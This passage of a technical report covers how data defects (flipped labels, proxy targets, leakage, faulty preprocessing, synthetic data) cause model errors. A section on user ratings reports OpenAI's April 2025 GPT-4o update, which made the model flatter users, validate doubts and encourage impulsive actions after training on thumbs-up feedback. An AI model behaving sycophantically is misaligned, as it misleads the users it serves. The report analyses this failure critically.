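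| Disagreement | "As well as" applied to the labels of one image | Two annotators count a construction worker as a pedestrian and a third does not | Keep every annotator's answer |
| Poor target | "Other than" applied to what the labels measure | The labels record where the driver braked, not where people stood | Compare the labels with a separate measure of what matters |

### How flipped labels move the threshold

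Suppose each image either contains a pedestrian (positive) or does not (negative). Let η be the true probability that an image with certain features is positive. Annotators wrongly mark a positive image as negative with probability a, and a negative image as positive with probability b. A positive label can therefore come from a correctly marked pedestrian or a falsely marked empty road:

P(positive label) = (1 − a)η + b(1 − η) = b + (1 − a − b)η

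With enough data, a well-calibrated model trained on these labels learns this probability instead of η. If the car brakes when the model's score exceeds 1/2, and a + b is less than 1, it really brakes when:

η > (1/2 − b) ÷ (1 − a − b)

| a | b | True probability needed to brake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | The threshold stays where it was |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.71 | The car misses pedestrians |
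| 0 | 0.3 | 0.29 | The car brakes for empty roads |

In the second row, an image with a 60% chance of containing a pedestrian gets a score of 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, so the car drives on. All three rows have a similar amount of error, but only the two with unequal flip rates move the threshold. A single figure for the share of wrong labels therefore omits the direction of the errors, which is the most important fact about them.

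The formula also shows that a higher η always gives a higher score as long as a + b is less than 1, so the model still ranks the images correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on classifying particles, concludes that the only difficulty in this case is finding the right threshold. As with the Perth bed forecasts, the AUC would not reveal the fault.

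Developers who know a and b can correct the threshold. With a = 0.3 and b = 0, the vehicle should brake at a score of 0.35 instead of 0.5. However, developers have to estimate the flip rates, and *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020) argues that they can't do this perfectly from the noisy data when the model's probabilities are imperfect. Carefully relabelling a sample gives an independent estimate, but the estimate is very uncertain if the sample is small. If experts find that annotators missed 30 of 100 pedestrians, the true value of a could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, so the uncorrected score threshold of 0.5 could correspond to a threshold on η between 0.64 and 0.83.

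Errors with equal flip rates also make estimates less precise. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) gives the matrix that reverses the flips, which contains the factor 1 ÷ (1 − a − b), where a and b are the flip rates. If both rates are 0.4, the factor is 5, so the correction makes any sampling error in the share of positive labels five times as large. If half the images are truly positive, a team then needs 25 times as many labels to estimate that share as precisely as it could with clean ones. Random error mostly wastes data, which matters little for common conditions but a lot for one with only forty examples.

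### Errors concentrated in one condition

*Binary classification with corrupted labels* (2021) covers error rates that are constant, that depend on the class, and, in the general case, that depend on the input. The last is the most dangerous for a safety team because no single threshold can correct it.

In the pedestrian example, annotators miss 40% of pedestrians at night and none by day. A daytime image with η = 0.6 gets a score of 0.6. A night image with η = 0.8 gets 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, so the model ranks the more likely pedestrian lower. Lowering the threshold to catch the night pedestrian would also make the car brake more often by day.

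If annotators get most cases in some condition wrong, the model learns the wrong answer. Suppose they label 60% of red traffic lights as green when low sun washes out the lamp. The model then learns to give red a score of only 0.4 in low sun, even when the light is certainly red. If low sun affects 1% of the images of red lights, these mistakes make only 0.6% of the labels on red lights wrong. The dataset would meet a limit of 2% wrong labels, yet the car could drive through a red light every time the sun was low. Any limit on label errors should therefore apply to each important slice as well as to the whole dataset.

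### Disagreement without a mistake

Annotators can disagree even when nobody has made a mistake. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) distinguishes the uncertainty about an example's label that can exist even in clean data from "noise", which is the additional uncertainty from the labelling process. For example, a blurred shape at the roadside may be a child or a bin, and even a careful annotator can't tell which from that photograph.

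Annotators can also disagree because of how the classes are defined. ImageNet, a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has two classes called "maillot". Annotators cannot reliably choose between classes with the same meaning, so retraining the annotators would waste money. The developers need to merge the classes or define the difference, just as they need a rule for whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian.

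Developers often settle disagreements between labelers by majority vote, which can discard useful information. Suppose five radiologists examine each scan, and for one type of shadow, one typically says "cancer" while four say "harmless". Suppose also that one in five of these patients has cancer. A majority vote labels every such scan as harmless, so the model learns that the risk is close to zero. A doctor who would order further tests at a risk of 5% should test all of these patients, but the model's estimate would fall below that threshold.

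Soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each class, would preserve the 20%. CIFAR-10H, a version of a common image dataset, has soft labels, but *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) notes that typical datasets do not. Vote shares let the team find the doubtful scans and obtain biopsy results for them, but they may not be correct probabilities, since all five radiologists may underestimate the same disease.

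### Finding wrong labels

The simplest check is to have several people label the same example. If each makes an independent mistake 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority of three is wrong in:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8% of cases, and a majority of five is wrong in about 0.9%. The calculation fails if the mistakes have a common cause. When low sun makes a red lamp look green, it does so for all five annotators, so the majority label is still wrong even though five labels cost five times as much as one.

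Teams often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of images as containing a pedestrian and agree on 93% of images. This sounds good, but if they had scattered their marks at random, they would still have agreed on 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5%. Kappa is therefore:

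(0.93 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.26

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so 0.26 is poor. For rare classes, kappa is much more informative than raw agreement. But even a kappa of 1 shows only that people apply the labels consistently, not that the labels are right.

Repeated labelling is expensive, so developers may use a model to decide which labels people should check. One such method is confident learning. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe roughly these steps:

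1. Developers split the data into parts and train a model on all but one part at a time. Each example then gets predicted probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, they take the examples with that label and average the predicted probability of that class. This average becomes the class's threshold.
3. If an image labelled "green" has a predicted probability of "red" at or above the threshold for red, the method counts it as a red light with the wrong label. If several classes pass their thresholds, it picks the most probable one.
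4. The counts provide an estimate of how often each class carries another class's label. Developers then remove the suspicious examples or send them to reviewers.

The separate thresholds allow for a model that is more confident about some classes than others. If the average is 0.9 for red and 0.6 for amber, a probability of 0.65 is enough to suspect that an image's true class is amber, but not that it is red. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds the errors exactly under certain conditions. One is that the chance of a wrong label depends on the image's true class and not on the image itself.

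The low-sun labels don't meet that condition. The model has learned from them that a washed-out red lamp is probably green, so its predictions agree with the wrong labels and the method doesn't flag them. If annotators had mislabelled 95% of these images, the method could even flag the few correct labels. Confident learning works best on scattered mistakes and can miss the concentrated ones that are most likely to matter for safety.

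It also raises many false alarms. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied it to ten well-known datasets. They had five paid workers check each flagged example, or each example in a sample for the two largest datasets, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed only 51% of the flagged errors. The false alarms included a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane, both correctly labelled but unusual. Developers who delete flagged examples without looking at them may therefore remove rare cases they need for coverage.

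The reviewers also made mistakes. One photograph labelled "tick" shows a camel spider, but the workers accepted the model's suggestion of "scorpion". In a separate check on ImageNet, experts spent about 67 seconds on each image instead of 5, and still agreed on only 77% of images before discussion. They found problems with 41% of the images the method had flagged and 16% of a random sample of the rest. Over half of the problems in the unflagged images were pictures that fitted two classes, and only about a fifth had a clearly better label. Including the unflagged images raised the estimate of faulty labels in ImageNet's validation set from 6% to nearly 20%, so the estimate depends almost as much on what counts as "wrong" as on how the errors are searched for.

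Human doubt about a label is also a poor guide to whether confident learning will flag it. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* found that the errors people recognised in CIFAR-10 did not match those flagged by confident learning. A team with enough money should use both, and also check a random sample of unflagged examples to estimate how many errors it has missed.

### Wrong labels in a test set

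Wrong training labels can make a model worse, whereas wrong test labels distort the measurement of a model that may be perfectly good. Suppose a two-class model is truly wrong on 1% of cases, and 3% of the test labels are wrong independently of the model's mistakes. The measured error includes cases where only the model is wrong and cases where only the label is wrong:

0.01 × 0.97 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0394

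The model's measured error is about 3.9%, nearly four times its true error. A perfect model would have a measured error of 3%, so it would fail a requirement of at most 2%. If the test labels contain the same systematic mistakes as the training labels, the measured error is too low instead. A model that reproduced every wrong label and made no other mistakes would have a measured error of zero and a true error of 3%. This is worse for safety, because nothing in the test result would prompt anyone to investigate.

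Northcutt and colleagues (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels were wrong across the ten datasets, from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10% for a collection of doodles. Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models on the whole test set. But on the 1,428 images for which reviewers had agreed on a new label, the correction moved NASNet, a large model, from first place to 29th and the much smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. NASNet's predictions matched more of the original wrong labels than ResNet-18's did, but matched 66% of the corrected labels compared with 82% for ResNet-18.

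Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn the annotators' habits more closely, but did not establish the cause. The comparison may also favour ResNet-18, because the proposed corrections came from ResNet-50, a model in the same family.

More recent audits have found much higher error rates in difficult tests. FrontierMath, a set of problems written by expert mathematicians, scores a model by comparing its answers with stored ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page later reported that a new version, released on 12 June after human review, addressed errors in 42% of them. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. The corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's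 *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of posts about AI. As with ImageNet, the errors affected absolute scores more than rankings. That might not matter to a buyer choosing between two models, but safety requirements usually set an absolute score.

Software tests can also serve as labels. SWE-bench Pro gives a model a programming task and uses hidden tests to decide whether its solution is correct. OpenAI recommended this benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) because the older SWE-bench Verified had become unreliable, but later retracted the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%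 of the public tasks). Software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%).

The faults correspond to the two directions of error in the threshold formula. Some tests required details missing from the instructions and so rejected correct solutions, which flipped their labels from positive to negative. Others checked too little and accepted incomplete solutions, which flipped their labels from negative to positive. The engineers chose this second fault as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, but the agents chose it in only 4.1%.

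The best pass rate on the benchmark rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of those passes may have been deserved, but we can't tell which from the score alone. OpenAI uses such results when deciding whether a model is safe to release, and tests that accept bad solutions lead to the opposite mistake from tests that reject good ones.

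The exact share of broken tasks is uncertain because the engineers reviewed only the flagged tasks. The ImageNet check suggests that the other 445 may contain more faults. But a commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That range excludes tasks with weak tests, which are broken but easy to pass.

### Correct labels for the wrong target

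None of these checks can find labels that are accurate but measure the wrong thing. The best-documented example is a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to select patients for extra care. It predicts each patient's costs for the following year as a substitute for how much care the patient will need. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined its scores for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital.

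The algorithm was roughly fair as a prediction of cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings showed the same pattern.

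The reason is that the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care, lower trust and discrimination by doctors may all contribute. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race from the data would not have helped. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

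They also trained new models on the same kind of data with different labels.

| | Label: total cost | Label: active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Black patients in the highest-risk 3% | 14.1% | 26.7% |
| Share of all costs in the highest-risk 3% | 16.5% | 12.1% |

This is strong evidence that the label caused much of the disparity, because only the training target changed. The second label is also imperfect, because chronic conditions are recorded only if someone has diagnosed them. Patients with poor access to doctors may therefore still look healthier than they are.

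The doctors who made most of the final decisions did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The diabetes worksheet relies on the clinician as a safeguard throughout, and Obermeyer's results are a reason to test that safeguard before counting on it.

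Repeated labelling would have found nothing wrong here, since everyone can agree on the size of a bill. The algorithm would also have scored well on a test set labelled with costs. Someone has to question the target itself. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' health outcomes or needs. Software can help to compare candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that a method called AEquity could identify the less biased label in this setting from only 1,024 patients. But the comparison used data on chronic conditions and avoidable costs as well as total cost. A company with only insurance bills would first have to collect a measure of health.

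### User ratings as labels

User ratings are convenient labels because they are plentiful and almost free. They record whether somebody liked an answer, which doesn't always mean the answer was good. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

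OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to score each answer. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It had first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

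A guideword team could have found this deviation by applying "other than" to what a thumbs-up measures, which gives "agreement instead of usefulness". Applying "more" to the weight of the ratings would then have led the team to ask what else was limiting agreement. Checking the ratings one by one would have found no error, because each label accurately recorded what a user clicked.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. The small user trials partly measured the same approval that the update had trained the model to seek. Users in these trials seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could delay a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers, who were judging something closer to the intended behaviour, said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive results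 from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

The evidence about the cause is weaker than in the hospital study. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment, blames a combination of changes and reports no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs ratings. It has since said it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over testers' concerns, even when the user trials look good.

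## Faults in ingestion, preprocessing and augmentation

Good data with correct labels can still be corrupted before it reaches the model. Software copies, joins, filters, rescales, splits and transforms the records, and each operation has its own intent. A team that examines only the finished dataset may miss a faulty operation, because the output often looks like ordinary data. For example, if a sorting error pairs every photograph with the next photograph's label, the total number of photographs and the count of each label are still correct. To find such an error, the team has to compare the operation's input with its output.

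Treating each operation as a node also makes the sequence guidewords "before" and "after" more useful, because developers can apply them to choices such as whether to remove duplicates before or after splitting the data. These guidewords mean little when the node is a folder of images.

### Truncated files, wrong units and bad joins

In autumn 2020, a well-documented ingestion fault caused the loss of English Covid-19 test results. It involved no learned model, but the same fault could occur in any pipeline that builds a training set. Commercial laboratories sent Public Health England (PHE) results as CSV files, a plain-text format with no length limit. PHE's software copied the results into Excel templates in the old XLS format, which holds at most 65,536 rows, and then loaded the templates into a central system. According to the BBC's *Excel*, a news report from October 2020, each result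 took up several rows, so a template was full after about 1,400 cases. The software left off the rest without an adequate warning.

Between 25 September and 2 October, PHE reported 50,786 cases and missed 15,841, or 24% of the total. Patients still received their results, but contact tracers got the details late. UKAuthority's *PHE confirms file size issue caused Covid-19 undercounting* reports that PHE identified the problem overnight on 2 October.

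A guideword team could have found this fault by applying "less" to the number of rows leaving the import step, which gives the deviation itself. They could also have applied "more" to the size of the incoming file and asked what happens when a file is too big for the template. The team would also have needed to know the file format. Matt Hancock, then health secretary, told Parliament that a limit on file size would not necessarily appear on a flowchart of the data process.

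As an immediate remedy, PHE split the results into smaller batches. This keeps each template below its limit, but a large enough batch could still lose rows without warning. Comparing the number of rows before and after each import would catch the loss, whatever its cause.

Missing data can also look like a valid value. In October 2017, after an automatic software reset, a signalling system on the Cambrian railway lines in Wales stopped supplying speed restrictions to trains. The Safety-Critical Systems Club records that six trains completed their journeys before the driver of the seventh noticed. The screen presumably looks much the same whether the restrictions failed to load or the line has none. A training set has the same weakness if the import software replaces missing values with zero.

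Changes of unit are harder to catch when the wrong numbers are plausible. In the AMLAS liver example, the expected range for bilirubin is 5.13 to 32.49 micromoles per litre. American hospitals usually record bilirubin in milligrams per decilitre, and 1 milligram per decilitre is about 17.1 micromoles per litre. A severely ill American patient with a recorded level of 10 therefore has about 171 micromoles per litre. If nobody converts the number, the 10 falls inside the expected range and the patient looks healthy.

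Joins, which combine records from two sources, can go wrong in several directions. Suppose developers join 10,000 patients to their blood tests:

- "Part of": the software drops 1,000 patients who have no blood test.
- "More": other patients have several tests, which adds 1,000 extra rows.
- "Other than": two hospitals use the same patient number, so one person's result ends up in another's record.

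The first two errors cancel out, so the joined table has exactly 10,000 rows. A team therefore needs to count distinct patients as well as rows. Neither count would reveal the third error. To find it, the team also needs to check a second identifier, such as date of birth.

### Filters that remove one group more than another

Developers filter data to remove blurred images, implausible readings or text in the wrong language. The intent should cover whom or what the filter removes as well as how much. Suppose 10% of a car's images come from night driving, and a blur filter removes 4% of daytime images and 40% of night images:

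- Share removed overall: 0.90 × 0.04 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 7.6%
- Night images among those kept: 0.06 ÷ 0.924 = 6.5%

The filter removed only 7.6% of the images overall, but it removed two-fifths of the night images, including most of the difficult ones. If developers apply the same filter to the test set, the test will also omit images like these, even though the car's camera will still capture them.

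*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes an example from medical research, a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases. These are often the hardest to diagnose, so the model's measured performance was probably too high. Applying the guideword "more" to the removal rate in each group would lead a team to look for such exclusions. Software can log the rate for each group, but a person should also look through a sample of the removed cases, since the affected group may not match any recorded attribute.

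### Scaling and training-serving skew

Many models need their inputs on a common scale. Developers usually subtract the mean of each feature and divide by its standard deviation:

z = (x − mean) ÷ standard deviation

The deviation "scaling computed on the wrong data" covers two faults with very different effects. In the first, developers calculate the mean from the whole dataset, including the test set. This breaks the separation between training and test data, but the effect is usually tiny, as the measurements below show.

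The other fault occurs when the model is in use. Suppose the training patients have a mean blood pressure of 130 and a standard deviation of 20, so a patient with a reading of 160 gets a z-score of 1.5. A hypertension clinic then runs the model with software that recalculates the mean from the clinic's own patients and gets 160. The same patient now gets a z-score of 0, and the model treats their blood pressure as average.

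This is an example of training-serving skew, where the pipeline computes a feature differently in use from how it did in training. Unlike drift, it can occur without any change in the world, so it can be present on the first day of use. It often arises because one team writes the program that prepares the training data and another team rewrites it for the deployed system. One program might convert text to lower case while the other keeps the capitals, so the model receives words it has never seen.

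Skew can also come from standard tools. *SysNoise* (2023) examines small differences in how systems prepare images. Some software decodes JPEG files with a faster, less exact calculation, which slightly changes the pixel values. Resizing methods also differ, and many hardware decoders use a different colour format from the one used in training. The paper reports that accuracy dropped when the decoding tool changed between training and use, even though a person might see no difference between the images.

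Skew is easier to test for than most data defects because the test needs no labels. Engineers can send the same raw inputs through the training and deployed versions of the pipeline and check that the results match within a small tolerance. Using the same program for both would prevent many cases, but this may be impossible when a car decodes images in hardware and the developers decode them on ordinary computers.

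### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that the deployed system will not have, or on information from the test set. Either can make the model perform better in testing than it will in use.

Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields and found that leakage affected 294 papers. By May 2024, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* listed 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. The increase comes from adding more reviews, so it doesn't show that leakage is becoming more common. Kapoor and Narayanan consider their original total a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The rates in individual reviews range from 18 of 122 papers in a neuroimaging review to all 17 papers in one on satellite imaging.

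One taxonomy divides leakage into eight types, which fit the guidewords fairly well. "Before" covers developers who fill gaps, choose features or oversample before they split the data. If they duplicate each rare case until there are ten copies and then split at random, almost every rare case in the test set also appears in the training set. "As well as" covers features that should not be used. One published study used blood-pressure drugs to predict hypertension, a fault the diabetes team would have missed because they left their "as well as" row blank. "Early" and "late" cover training on records from after the test period. The remaining types include test sets drawn from the wrong population and patients who appear in both the training and test sets.

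Two preprints measured how much different kinds of leakage raise a model's score. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, made 600 paired comparisons on eight datasets. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, used a collection of 2,047 datasets. The table shows the average rise in AUC, in hundredths.

| What developers did wrong | Rise | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated scaling from all the data | −0.01 | Sharma |
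| Filled gaps with medians from all the data | −0.11 | Sharma |
| Trained on copies of 20% of the test cases | 1.52 | Sharma |
| Chose features using the test labels | 1.93 | Sharma |
| Calculated category averages using the test labels | 2.42 | Sharma |
| Split at random although the data change over time | 2.3 | Roth |
| Chose the best of several models on the test set | 4.0 | Roth |
| Reported the best of ten random seeds | 4.5 | Roth |

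Target encoding, which replaces a category with the average outcome of its records, shows the mechanism. For example, developers might replace each patient's postcode with the share of patients there who are ill. If a postcode has c patients and the calculation includes the test set, each patient's own outcome makes up 1/c of that share, or half when there are two patients. Sharma tested this with categories that had no connection to the outcome. The score rose by 0.0587 with about two records per category, but by only 0.0061 with fifty.

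Roth also found that fitting the scaling on all the data had a negligible effect, which supports Sharma's result. The exact figures are a less reliable guide to other systems, because both studies used tables rather than images or text, and Sharma added meaningless features to make some kinds of leakage measurable. The effects also varied by dataset. The postcode-style leak raised the score by 0.0979 on one and by almost nothing on another, where the model was already nearly perfect.

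The small effect of filling gaps seems to conflict with one of Kapoor and Narayanan's cases. They re-examined studies that claimed complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression. One study had filled gaps in the training and test data together, and two had wrongly reused a dataset with filled gaps. After correction, the complex models were not substantively better. The filling method may explain the difference. A median carries almost no information about any one case, but a value filled in using the outcome or closely related records can carry a lot.

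Sharma recommends splitting the data first and fitting every later operation on the training part alone. This prevents most "before" deviations, but developers can still test twenty models on the same test set and report the best. A worksheet should therefore include the number of times anyone uses the test set, with "more" as the guideword.

### Transformations that change the correct label

Augmentation is meant to produce new samples with correct labels. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after mirroring, but a left-turn sign becomes a right-turn sign, so the label "left" is now wrong.

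Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of both signs, and software mirrors a fraction q of each without changing the labels. Among the images that now show a left-turn sign, the share with the label "left" is:

1 − q

If the software mirrors half the images, a common setting, but leaves their labels unchanged, half the labels are wrong, and the labels carry no information about which way to turn. Both flip rates then equal 0.5, the case in the previous section that no threshold can correct. If developers swap the label whenever they mirror a sign, mirroring gives them useful extra examples of both signs.

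Other transformations can fail in less obvious ways. These examples are invented.

| Operation | Guideword | Possible deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Mirroring a sign | Reverse | A right-turn sign keeps the label "left" |
| Mirroring a whole street | As well as | The sign is correct, but British traffic now drives on the right |
| Cropping | Part of | The crop removes the pedestrian and keeps the label |
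| Changing colours | Other than | A red lamp becomes amber |
| Darkening | More | Nobody could read the signal any longer |
| Any augmentation | Before | Altered copies of one photograph enter both the training and test sets |

A transformation can be safe for one class and unsafe for another, so the team should examine each pair of class and transformation. The road-sign system in the AMLAS guidance has 43 classes, so six transformations would give 258 pairs. A person could label a few examples of each pair without seeing the original labels. Checking the error for each class on an unaltered test set would also expose the mirrored signs, but an augmented test set could contain the same mistake.

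### Training on synthetic data

Developers can also generate samples with a simulator or another model. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites Shumailov and colleagues (2024) among those who found that repeatedly training each model on the output of the one before can cause model collapse, in which rare cases and variety disappear.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) attributes collapse to three kinds of error that build up over generations. A finite sample misses some rare cases, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best approximation the model could represent.

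A simple calculation shows the sampling error. Suppose developers fit a bell curve to n measurements, draw n new values from the curve, and fit the next curve to those values alone. Each fit measures spread around the sample's own mean, which makes the variance slightly too small on average. After k fits, the expected share of the original variance is:

(1 − 1/n)ᵏ

After 100 successive fits to 100 values each, 37% of the variance remains. Values more than two standard deviations from the mean made up 4.6% of the real data, but a normal curve with the reduced variance would produce only about 0.1% of its values that far out.

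Now suppose the developers keep all the earlier values, including the real ones, and add each new batch to the pool. In the j-th fit, the newest batch is only 1/j of the pool, and the expected share becomes:

(1 − 1/n) × (1 − 1/(4n)) × (1 − 1/(9n)) × … × (1 − 1/(k²n))

*Is model collapse inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) responds to the collapse result by arguing that developers can avoid collapse by accumulating real and synthetic data instead of replacing one with the other. After 100 fits, 98% of the variance remains.

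Later work has narrowed the reply. According to *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) found that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulation only delays collapse, and other work in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. Accumulation also has a practical drawback, since the pool in the calculation grows to 100 times its original size.

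Fresh real data can help, but the amount matters. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies image-generating models that train on a mixture of new real samples and their own output. When only 10% of each round's data was real, the distribution gradually spread out. Collapse can therefore widen the distribution as well as narrow it, so a team that checks only for lost variety could miss it.

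These results concern repeated training on generated data. They don't show that adding synthetic rain to real road photographs once is harmful. The main concern in that case is whether the rain looks real. For a guideword team, the relevant parameter is the share of real data in each round of training, and the guideword is "less". The team can measure that share only if the developers have recorded where each sample came from, because good synthetic samples look like real ones.

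### What automated validation catches

People cannot inspect every record that passes through a pipeline, so developers use software to check each batch. Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, argue that input errors can cancel out any gains in a model's speed and accuracy. *Deequ data quality validation for machine learning pipelines* lists accidental changes of scale and unknown category names as errors that can change predictions and be hard to notice.

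There are three main kinds of check. A schema check compares each batch with a written description of its columns, which gives their types, whether values may be missing, and which categories are allowed. A range check looks for impossible or unlikely values. A distribution check compares two batches, such as last week's data with this week's, or training data with data collected in use. One simple measure of the distance between two batches is the largest difference in any category's share. If 10% of training images and 4% of this week's images show rain, and no other category's share differs by more, the distance is 0.06.

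The table applies these checks to faults from this section.

| Fault | Schema or range check | Distribution check | More direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet drops the last rows | No | Possibly | Compare row counts |
| One hospital uses another unit for bilirubin | Often not | Yes, if the team compares hospitals | Require a unit with every value |
| Text has capitals in use but not in training | Yes, if the schema lists allowed values | Yes | Run both pipelines on the same input |
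| Each image has the next image's label | No | No | Look at a sample of pairs |
| A patient is in both training and test sets | No | No | Search for shared patient numbers |
| Mirrored signs keep their old labels | No | No | Label a sample again |

The checks are best at finding values that are malformed or whose overall pattern has changed, and poor at finding wrong relations between values that each look normal. They can also miss an obvious loss of data if their limits are loose. The Covid-19 fault removed 24% of cases over eight days, so an alarm set for a 30% fall in the total would not have gone off.

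Tighter limits produce more false alarms. Suppose software checks the 14,000 features in the diabetes data every day, and each check has a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. That makes an average of 14 false alarms a day, or 98 a week. If the software also finds one real fault a week, only about 1% of alarms are genuine, and staff may stop reading them. Developers can reduce the number of false alarms by setting tight limits only for the most influential features, but they may then miss faults in the others.

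Software can also examine the operations themselves for leakage. Roth cites a tool by Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025) that follows training and test data through a program's code. Its precision was 93%, meaning that about 93 of every 100 warnings were correct, but this figure does not count the leaks it missed. Such a tool could detect that a program calculates category averages before splitting the data, but it could not determine from the code that two patient numbers belong to the same person.

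## Whether data defects map onto model hazards

Row counts, repeated labelling and code analysis can find faults in a dataset, but someone still has to work out what each fault will do to the model. On a guideword worksheet, the team does this by reasoning. When the diabetes team wrote that too many patients had a high BMI, and that predictions would be less accurate at low BMI as a result, they were claiming that a defect in the data would cause an error in the model. A team that also names a hazard, such as a patient with untreated hypertension, is making a further claim about what happens in the clinic.

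If a defect can lead to a hazard through only one kind of error, the two claims combine as follows:

P(hazard | defect) = P(error | defect) × P(hazard | error)

The first probability depends on the defect, the learning algorithm and the rest of the data, and the second depends on the system around the model.

The experiments so far give good support to the claim that data defects cause model errors, but they contradict the stronger claim that each defect leads to one hazard and each hazard traces back to one defect. A worksheet with one cause and one effect in each row also encourages this stronger reading. If it were true, a team could remove a hazard by repairing one thing in the data.

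### Damaging one property at a time

The most direct test is to take a dataset, damage one property by a known amount and retrain the model. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) did this for six properties in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, using 15 algorithms and nine tabular datasets, such as credit records and used-car prices. They damaged the data in steps of 10% for most properties, ran each setting five times and averaged the results. They also compared damage to the training data alone, to the test data alone and to both. Damaged test inputs simulate poor data reaching a finished model.

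The table gives Budach and colleagues' overall ratings for classification, where the model picks a category, and regression, where it predicts a number. They did not use guidewords, so the guidewords in the second column are a translation.

| Property | Guideword | Damage | Effect on classification | Effect on regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent representation | As well as | One category gets several names | Low | Low |
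| Missingness | Part of | A placeholder, such as −1 for age, replaces random values | High | High |
| Accuracy of features | Other than | Random changes to categories and numbers | High | High |
| Accuracy of labels | Other than | Random changes to the labels | High | High |
| Uniqueness | More | Exact copies of records | Low | Moderate |
| Class balance | More or less | Unequal class sizes | Moderate | Moderate |

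Mohammed and colleagues published an extended version of the study in 2025. In the lecture *Beyond Accuracy*, co-author Harmouch (2025) lists the same six properties and says the new version covers ten datasets and 5,640 experiments. The additions include gradient boosting, a widely used method that combines many decision trees.

Because these experiments changed only one property at a time, they are good evidence that the damage caused the fall in performance. They also suggest that a team with a large table and little time should probably look for missing values and wrong labels before duplicates.

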